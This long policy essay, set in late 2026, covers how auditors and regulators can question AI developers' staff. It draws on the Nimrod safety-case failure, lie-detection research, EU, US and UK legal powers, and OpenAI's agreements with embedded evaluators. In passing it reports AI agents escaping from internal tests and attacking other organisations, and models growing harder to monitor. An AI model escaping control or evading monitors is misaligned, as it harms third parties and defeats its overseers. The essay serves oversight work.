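The safety case for the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft looked complete but was not. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited.

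The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod under contract to the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. After the accident, an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*).

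Haddon-Cave's team spent about 20 months on the inquiry. They studied many thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Like auditors of AI developers, they had no statutory powers, but they had far more time and more witnesses than METR has had in any of its reviews.

Some of the most damaging facts were in the files. The Nimrod Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "Open" and about 30% "Unclassified", with only a vague recommendation for further work on many of them. An auditor with the hazard records could have counted the unfinished entries without talking to anyone. The files also contained earlier warnings, such as a 1998 airworthiness report, cited in the Review, that drew attention to low staffing,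 declining experience and a general sense of overstretch.

Other findings must have depended more on witnesses. The Review concluded that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the Ministry's project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Slides and minutes can show part of what happened at a meeting, but investigators usually have to ask the people present what they understood and what they chose not to mention. The Review also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and people rarely write down an assumption that all their colleagues share.

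This assumption helps explain why the safety case was so poor. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how preparing it became what the Review called an "archaeological" exercise. The people working on it gathered design data and other historical documents when they should have been analysing the aircraft afresh. A reader of the files could see that the analysis was missing, but would have found it harder to learn why so many experienced people thought this acceptable.

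Sworn testimony at the inquest, which was separate from the Review, added an admission from the customer's side. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry's project team, told the coroner that a mistake during the hazard assessment had kept them from identifying the danger. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the time of the inquest.

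The Nimrod case also shows how live conversation can mislead. The Ministry and QinetiQ met BAE's staff in person and came away falsely reassured. The Review found that QinetiQ signed off the work without having read BAE's reports, and that neither QinetiQ nor the Ministry had asked "some intelligent questions". To ask them, somebody would have had to read the list of hazards first, and an obvious question would then have been why 40% of the hazards were still open.

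Haddon-Cave's team knew that an aircraft had burned and roughly where the fire had started. An auditor reviewing a safety case before any accident would have to decide, without such knowledge, which of many open hazards to ask about. The companies also did not accept everything in the Review. BAE said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That dispute does not affect the count of unfinished hazards.

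### Lies, memory and coaching

People are generally poor at telling whether somebody is lying by watching and listening, though many believe they can. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers, covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average these people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

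At those rates, an auditor learns almost nothing from whether an engineer seems honest. Suppose that 10% of the engineers who give a particular assurance are lying. The chance that an engineer is lying rises only to about 12% if the auditor finds them suspicious, and falls to about 9% if they seem honest. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only watch, which is another reason to think an auditor loses little by questioning engineers by phone.

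Interviewers do better when they hold evidence that the witness does not know about. In an experiment that Maria Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect. Some had been taught to ask detailed questions before revealing the evidence, so that a liar would contradict it. Of these trainees, 85% correctly judged whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56% of the others. This was a single experiment with a staged theft, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. An auditor could do the same by reading the training logs before the interview and asking the engineer to describe the run before showing them the logs. This would also expose honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies.

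Staff may also misremember events, and an interviewer's wording can make this worse. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 16 of the first group and seven of the second remembered seeing broken glass, though the film had shown none. An auditor who asks an engineer when the company "started penalising" a model's reasoning may similarly plant the idea that it did. University of San Diego's *Auditor-Client Communications* reports advice to train junior auditors in how they phrase questions in person, because the phrasing can affect both the client's answer and how the auditor interprets it.

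Coaching can remove much of the spontaneity that makes live answers attractive. American lawyers may not tell a witness to lie, but they routinely prepare witnesses for a deposition by reviewing likely questions and relevant documents with them. They commonly advise the witness to answer only the question asked. A witness who follows this advice will not mention an undocumented practice or a forgotten spreadsheet unless the questioner asks about it. A developer's lawyers could give employees the same advice before an unsworn interview with an auditor. The auditor could ask each employee how they were prepared, and report any refusal to answer.

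Financial auditing rules reflect these weaknesses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, says in its standard on audit evidence that questioning a company's staff does not provide sufficient evidence on its own. To conclude that one of the company's controls works, an auditor must do something more, such as inspect records or repeat the procedure. The rule covers both written and spoken answers. The Board still requires auditors to question managers and others about the risk of fraud, so it evidently considers questioning useful for finding out where to look.

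If AI auditors adopted this rule, an engineer's statement that a monitor covered every agent would not be enough evidence by itself. The auditor would also have to check the monitor's records or try to get an agent past it, as METR's evaluator did at Anthropic.

### Which gains survive

The strongest reasons to question staff are that the auditor can ask follow-up questions and learn of new evidence. Both can lead to something the auditor can check without trusting the speaker. If an engineer mentions a spreadsheet of agents that the monitor skips, and the auditor then obtains it, it hardly matters whether the engineer has a poor memory or has spoken to a lawyer. Learning about undocumented practices is almost as strong a reason when the engineer can demonstrate them. Without a demonstration or a record, the auditor has only a description, which may be of how the work is supposed to happen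 rather than how it does.

Auditors also benefit from comparing employees' separate accounts and measuring how much they disagree, but this benefit comes mostly from asking people individually rather than from conversation. Auditors would get most of it by sending private written questions to many employees, which would leave more time to interview the few whose answers stand out.

The case for unpolished answers is weaker, because Saiewitz found a small effect in an experiment with no live answers, and coaching could easily cancel it. Auditors should not give weight to whether a witness looks honest.

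Testimony is the best source for some questions, such as whether staff felt pressure to approve a release. Interviews about these questions are worth doing even though the auditor may not be able to confirm the answers. The auditor should report how many people gave each answer and how they came to be interviewed, and should not present staff impressions as fact.

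## Legal powers to demand documents and answers

METR could question Anthropic's staff only because Anthropic agreed. Some public authorities do not need a developer's agreement. By late 2026, the European Commission had used new powers to question AI companies, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several of them, and Alabama had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Private auditors have gained much weaker powers. One US state will soon entitle them to see a developer's materials, but no AI law in the EU or the United States appears to let them compel an employee to answer questions.

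| Power | Who may ask | What they may demand | Penalty for refusal or falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Documents, written answers and access to the model, from the developer | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | The Commission's AI Office | Records, and oral or written explanations from staff during an inspection | Fine on the company for false information, up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million; police help if someone obstructs an inspection |
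| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit, from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | Documents, sworn written answers and sworn testimony, from companies or individuals | Court order to comply; prosecution for false statements |
| Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | State attorney general | Documents, in the subpoena to OpenAI | None stated in the subpoena |
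| UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 20 | Safety inspector | Documents, and answers from anyone likely to have relevant information | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission different powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the AI systems that companies build on them. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

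For models, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission can therefore ask for existing records and put new questions in the same letter, which must state its purpose and a deadline. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

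Developers do not reply under oath, but they can be fined under Article 101 if they "intentionally or negligently" ignore a request or supply bad information. The fine can therefore cover sincere but negligent mistakes, which would not be punishable under an oath. For example, a developer that told the Commission, without checking, that no grader had seen a model's chain of thought could face a fine even if everyone involved believed the answer. For mistakes like this, the threat of a fine gives a company a better reason to search its records than an oath would.

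If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

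In principle, this is better technical access than any outside evaluator of a frontier developer has had. However, existing evaluators may have trouble qualifying. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have learned how these companies work largely through such contracts.

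Neither the two articles nor the implementing regulation lets the Commission compel an interview with the people who built a model. The closest alternative is a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may start before it requests information or access. The dialogue can cover internal testing, safeguards and procedures, so it could resemble a call between an auditor and a developer's staff. But the articles do not specify who must attend, and they set no penalty for declining to talk.

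The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, expressly allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents and to record what they say. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, but this may make little practical difference, since nothing in the Act seems to prevent the Commission from talking to a willing engineer, and an engineer could refuse under either law.

### Explanations from staff during an inspection

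Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 added a power to question staff, but only in inspections of AI systems. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

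Under the new Article 75a, AI Office officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for "oral or written explanations" of facts or documents connected with the inspection, and record the answers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of these powers to the competition-law powers the Commission has long used for surprise inspections of suspected cartels.

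These explanations are the closest thing in the AI Act to a deposition. An official can ask an engineer how a monitor works and follow up on the answer. But the engineer is not under oath, the questions must relate to the subject of the inspection, and the company pays any fine for false information. Many of the relevant staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California. Article 75a permits remote inspections, but does not make clear whether officials could use one to question an employee there.

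The boundary between models and systems may also cause disputes. Officials inspecting ChatGPT could ask how OpenAI monitors it. If they asked what text a grader had received during training, OpenAI could object that the question was about the model and belonged in a written request under Article 91. The officials might reply that they could not judge the chatbot's safety without knowing how OpenAI had trained the underlying model. The power is only months old, so courts have had little time to consider the point.

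The AI Office may appoint outside auditors to help it, which might be the best way for a private auditor to benefit from legal compulsion. But the powers to enter premises and question staff belong to the Office's officials, so an auditor who wanted to hear from a particular engineer would have to persuade an official to question them. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, which would prevent routine deletion before an auditor arrives.

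### The first requests to AI developers

The European Commission began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One group went to developers, including some with the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

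It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In an investigation of an AI system, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat a request about its model as optional, whatever its title.

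In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It sent more questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

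Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the November questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission would have to examine logs or test the companies' monitoring to find incidents they have missed.

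In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research activities and the agents escaped during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their research.

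### What an auditor gets under Illinois law

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

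Under the Act, the developer chooses the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act.

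A developer could refuse to let the auditor interview the engineer who configured a model's graders, arguing that the Act entitles the auditor only to materials, which do not include what an engineer remembers. The auditor could reasonably respond that it cannot meet its professional standards without interviews. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and financial auditors routinely question staff. If the developer still refused, the auditor could either resign or describe the refusal in its report.

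But the auditor could not force the engineer to talk. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. A developer could also switch the following year to an auditor less interested in interviews.

The audit covers less than a safety case does. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its published safety framework, and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure this. A developer with a weak framework could still pass. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the audit report must list any material deviations, the reasons for them and the auditor's recommendations. This would still help someone reviewing a safety case, because many safety cases assume that staff follow the written safeguards.

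Carahsoft says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to read that version. The attorney general might be able to obtain it through an ordinary investigation, but the Act gives the state no routine way to check what the developer removed.

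### Other state and federal proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they need not give an auditor any particular access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised.

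SB 53 may help auditors less directly, by forbidding a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers public claims in a risk report even if no one has sworn to them. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had never checked its claim about graders could probably show good faith, but might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.

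SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue over retaliation. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not name private auditors. An engineer who takes a concern directly to METR therefore has less certain protection than one who takes it to the government, even though METR may understand the problem better.

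Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt more directly with private reviewers. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Under the original version of the bill, certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm that its model caused. A certifier could have insisted on interviews by refusing to certify a developer that declined them, much as METR can refuse to endorse a conclusion. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and conflicts of interest. It mainly covered auditors' duties and would not have given them power over a developer's employees.

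Congress has not passed a law on audits of frontier AI. Two legislators, one from each party, have released the "Great American AI Act" as a discussion draft, the stage before a bill is formally introduced. DLA Piper cites it as an example of independent audits under consideration. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying.

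Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. The next Congress may therefore be more willing to regulate.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Like litigants, the FTC can already demand documents, sworn written answers and oral testimony. When it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand for any of these to a company or an individual engineer. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets it order a company to answer specific questions in writing, and it can require those answers to be under oath. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about companion chatbots.

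If the recipient refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency risks up to five years in prison. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a witness, but not a company, to refuse to give answers that might be self-incriminating.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation, including of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the FTC takes testimony from staff, it could be the first US regulator to question frontier developers' employees under oath about safety. The benefit to outside auditors would be limited, because the FTC generally has to keep such evidence confidential unless it brings a case. Its job also differs from an auditor's, since it might establish that a company misled the public about a safeguard without deciding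 whether the model was safe enough.

### Alabama's request for names

On 20 August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, making 16 requests with a deadline of 14 September. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes the subpoena as a consumer protection demand based on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Some requests went well beyond the attack, including one for material on every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no time limit, and another for evidence of concerns that OpenAI lacked policies for safe evaluation.

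The eighth request was for OpenAI to identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about testing any of its models. An investigator could use this list to choose witnesses, since a company choosing its own may leave out the people who objected.

However, OpenAI would have to compile the list, so its managers and lawyers might learn about concerns that employees had shared only with a colleague. Staff who expect to be named in a government file may also keep quiet next time. The subpoena grew out of a letter in which 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. That assurance would reduce the risk if OpenAI gave it and staff believed it. An auditor could lower the risk further by asking for the text of each concern with a code in place of the employee's name. An independent person could hold the key to the codes and ask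 the employees whether they were willing to talk.

Alabama also demanded a log of any material withheld as privileged, and a notarised affidavit stating that OpenAI had not concealed, altered or falsified anything. METR had no such affidavit when it investigated the same attack, and had to find the gaps in its transcripts by sampling. An investigator with legal powers could demand an affidavit and then test it by sampling.

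The subpoena may be hard to enforce. It stated no penalty and, according to The Next Web, none of the requests mentioned Alabama consumers or conduct directed at Alabama. OpenAI could challenge the subpoena's scope on that ground, and the state would presumably have to ask a court to compel an answer.

### Inspectors in older industries

Regulators of some other dangerous or sensitive industries can question staff as a normal part of their work. Charnock and colleagues cite US banking and nuclear power as models for embedded assessments. Federal examiners of national banks can put a bank's officers and agents under oath. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are entitled to the same immediate access to US nuclear plants as regular employees.

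British safety law is an especially close comparison because it combines safety cases with powers to demand documents and answers. A company may not operate an offshore oil or gas installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The Health and Safety Executive, which is part of that regulator, can then use its general powers to check whether the installation matches the safety case.

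Section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allows an inspector to require documents and to question anyone the inspector reasonably believes has relevant information, including contractors and former employees. The witness must answer and, if asked, sign a declaration that the answers are true. The witness may choose one companion to attend, and the inspector decides who else may be present. A manager therefore cannot insist on sitting in, although an employee might choose the company's lawyer as companion.

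A witness who refuses to answer commits a criminal offence. So does anyone who prevents another person from answering, or who knowingly or recklessly gives false information in response to a legal requirement. An engineer on an oil platform therefore has much less freedom to stay silent than an AI company engineer whom METR asks for an interview.

An answer that an inspector compels under section 20 is not admissible in any proceedings against the person who gave it, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. The employer has no such protection, so if an engineer admits under section 20 that the company skipped a safety test, a prosecutor could use the answer against the company. When inspectors suspect an individual of an offence, they normally interview that person under caution instead, and the person may then remain silent.

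The case of Ernest Saunders, chief executive of Guinness, shows why the limit matters. In the 1980s, government inspectors investigating Guinness's takeover of the drinks company Distillers compelled him to answer their questions. They used powers under company law, which lacked section 20's protection, and prosecutors read his answers to the jury at his trial. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that using the answers to convict him had made the trial unfair, but it did not object to the inspectors asking the questions.

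The protection in section 20 covers a witness's answer but does not expressly cover evidence that the inspector finds by following it up. In the United States, a witness whom the government forces to testify despite invoking the Fifth Amendment must receive immunity that also covers evidence derived from the testimony. Section 20 also has no express exception for lies, which could complicate the prosecution of a witness for a false answer. Making an answer inadmissible in court does not stop an employer from dismissing the witness over it, though employment laws may.

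A law of this kind for AI developers would suit an investigator who mainly wants to know whether a safety case is true. An engineer who had accidentally let a grader see a model's reasoning could admit it without giving prosecutors a confession. But if the exposure turned out to be deliberate, prosecutors could not use the answer to convict the engineer and would need the training logs or another witness.

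## Company control over who speaks and what is published

An auditor who works by agreement has to negotiate with the company over who sits in on interviews, which employees it may question, and how much of their testimony it may publish. A British safety inspector, by contrast, can decide who sits in on an interview.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give those evaluators considerably less.

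### Four agreements with OpenAI

The four organisations have different jobs and different terms. This table draws on the announcements quoted by thezvi and on press reports.

| Assessor | Subject | Access to staff | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
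| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None mentioned | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Findings, but not about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | None mentioned | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

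Apollo has the broadest task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, with a longer one planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

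OpenAI published protocols alongside the agreements, covering such matters as disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### Choosing the witnesses

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who was not selected approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. It also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list.

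In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The company can therefore influence the choice of assessors as well as the choice of staff they speak to.

If the list of approved interviewees omits everyone who knows of an error, interviews can fail to reveal it. The rule about unsolicited approaches could do as much harm, because an employee who seeks out an auditor often has something specific to say, and OpenAI learns of the approach before the auditor has heard much from the employee. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report in 2025, it could contact employees privately, including some who had not volunteered.

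OpenAI does have a reason to want notice, since an engineer who has not been told what the assessment covers might reveal an unrelated trade secret. As a compromise, Apollo could draw names at random from the people who worked on a training run, submit the list to OpenAI for approval, and report how many names OpenAI rejected. OpenAI could still protect its secrets, and readers could see how much it had shaped the sample.

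Companies also want some control over what happens once assessors are inside. In October, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch embedded teams work. This is a normal precaution against leaks. Homewood and colleagues suggest escorting reviewers and recording which files each one opens. But an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to say so in front of an escort. The agreement could let escorts supervise work on documents and code but keep them out of interviews.

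Von Arx says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. With access, an assessor could compare what engineers tell one another privately with what they say in interviews.

### The attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

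Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a grader saw the model's chain of thought during part of a training run. If Apollo finds the chain of thought in the grader's records, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI does, the engineer's recollection becomes a company statement, much like an answer to an interrogatory but not under oath. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but apparently not what the engineer said. Readers would then know that a question about grading remained open, but not how many training episodes it concerned.

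There is a good case for a rule like this. People misremember, and financial auditors are also not allowed to rely on a client's spoken answers alone. The rule gives Apollo a reason to look for records, which are better evidence of what a grader received than anyone's memory. It also makes an employee's casual remarks less likely to be quoted in a public report.

However, Apollo can establish a fact independently only if it has access to the evidence. OpenAI limits that access to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or raises security or intellectual property concerns. If the engineer's remark concerned a run outside the agreed scope, Apollo would probably depend on OpenAI's attestation.

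The rule works worst for facts that people know but have not recorded. If three researchers said they had felt pressure to approve a training run, Apollo would be unlikely to find a record of the pressure, and OpenAI would be unlikely to attest to it. In a lawsuit, the researchers' testimony would itself be evidence, and the company could call other witnesses to dispute it.

Asking for an attestation may also expose the employee who prompted the request. If only three people know how a particular grader worked, OpenAI could infer from a precise question about it roughly whom Apollo has been talking to. Apollo could reduce this risk by routinely asking for attestations on every assumption the safety case depends on, so that no single request stands out. It could then publish how many attestations it had requested on each claim and how many OpenAI had declined. Readers should worry much more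 about 12 refusals in 15 requests than about one in 40.

### How far this falls short of the promise

Apollo Research had itself argued for more access seven weeks before the agreement. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it said that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It pointed out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

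According to thezvi, all three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised the auditors continued, employee-like access.

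OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company says its protocols balance access with security and confidentiality. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should carry it out.

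The terms fall short of what Altman promised, since an ordinary employee can use Slack and talk to colleagues without prior approval. Whether they are adequate depends on the claim Apollo is checking. Apollo may need only the records of one training run and a few hours with the people who managed it to find out whether that run rewarded subversion, but it would need much freer access to discover a problem that nobody has suspected.

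Early signs from the pilot are discouraging. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in effect that the assignment had shrunk to "one part of one model's training". If the quotation is accurate, Apollo is already using what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. These rights do not give Apollo more evidence, but they make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a broad one.

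### Negotiating over publication

The public commitments to independence left open what evaluators could publish. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. The companies feared that the reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry proprietary information to competitors. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it could also keep auditors from learning about normal practice at other companies.

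Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms would be looser than those in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic said its terms depended on whether it had worked with an evaluator before. Evaluators it has worked with, which would include METR, control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while they build a working relationship. METR would therefore have more freedom than it had in early 2026, when Anthropic could have blocked its review of the Opus 4.6 report.

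Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). However, Anthropic said in September that exactly what they could see and how they would report it was still unsettled. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Faculty may have less control over its own report than METR does, despite having the most access to Anthropic of any evaluator. Accenture also works with Anthropic separately to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

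Under the OpenAI agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is useful, but the same passage can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, a description of how a monitor failed might help a competitor build a better one and would also embarrass OpenAI. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

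According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time for the company to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the finding is that a safety case rests on a false statement, a long delay would let people go on relying on that statement, so the contract should set a deadline.

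A company can influence a report without the right to edit it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident when making their decisions. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that receiving free computing and access to non-public models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

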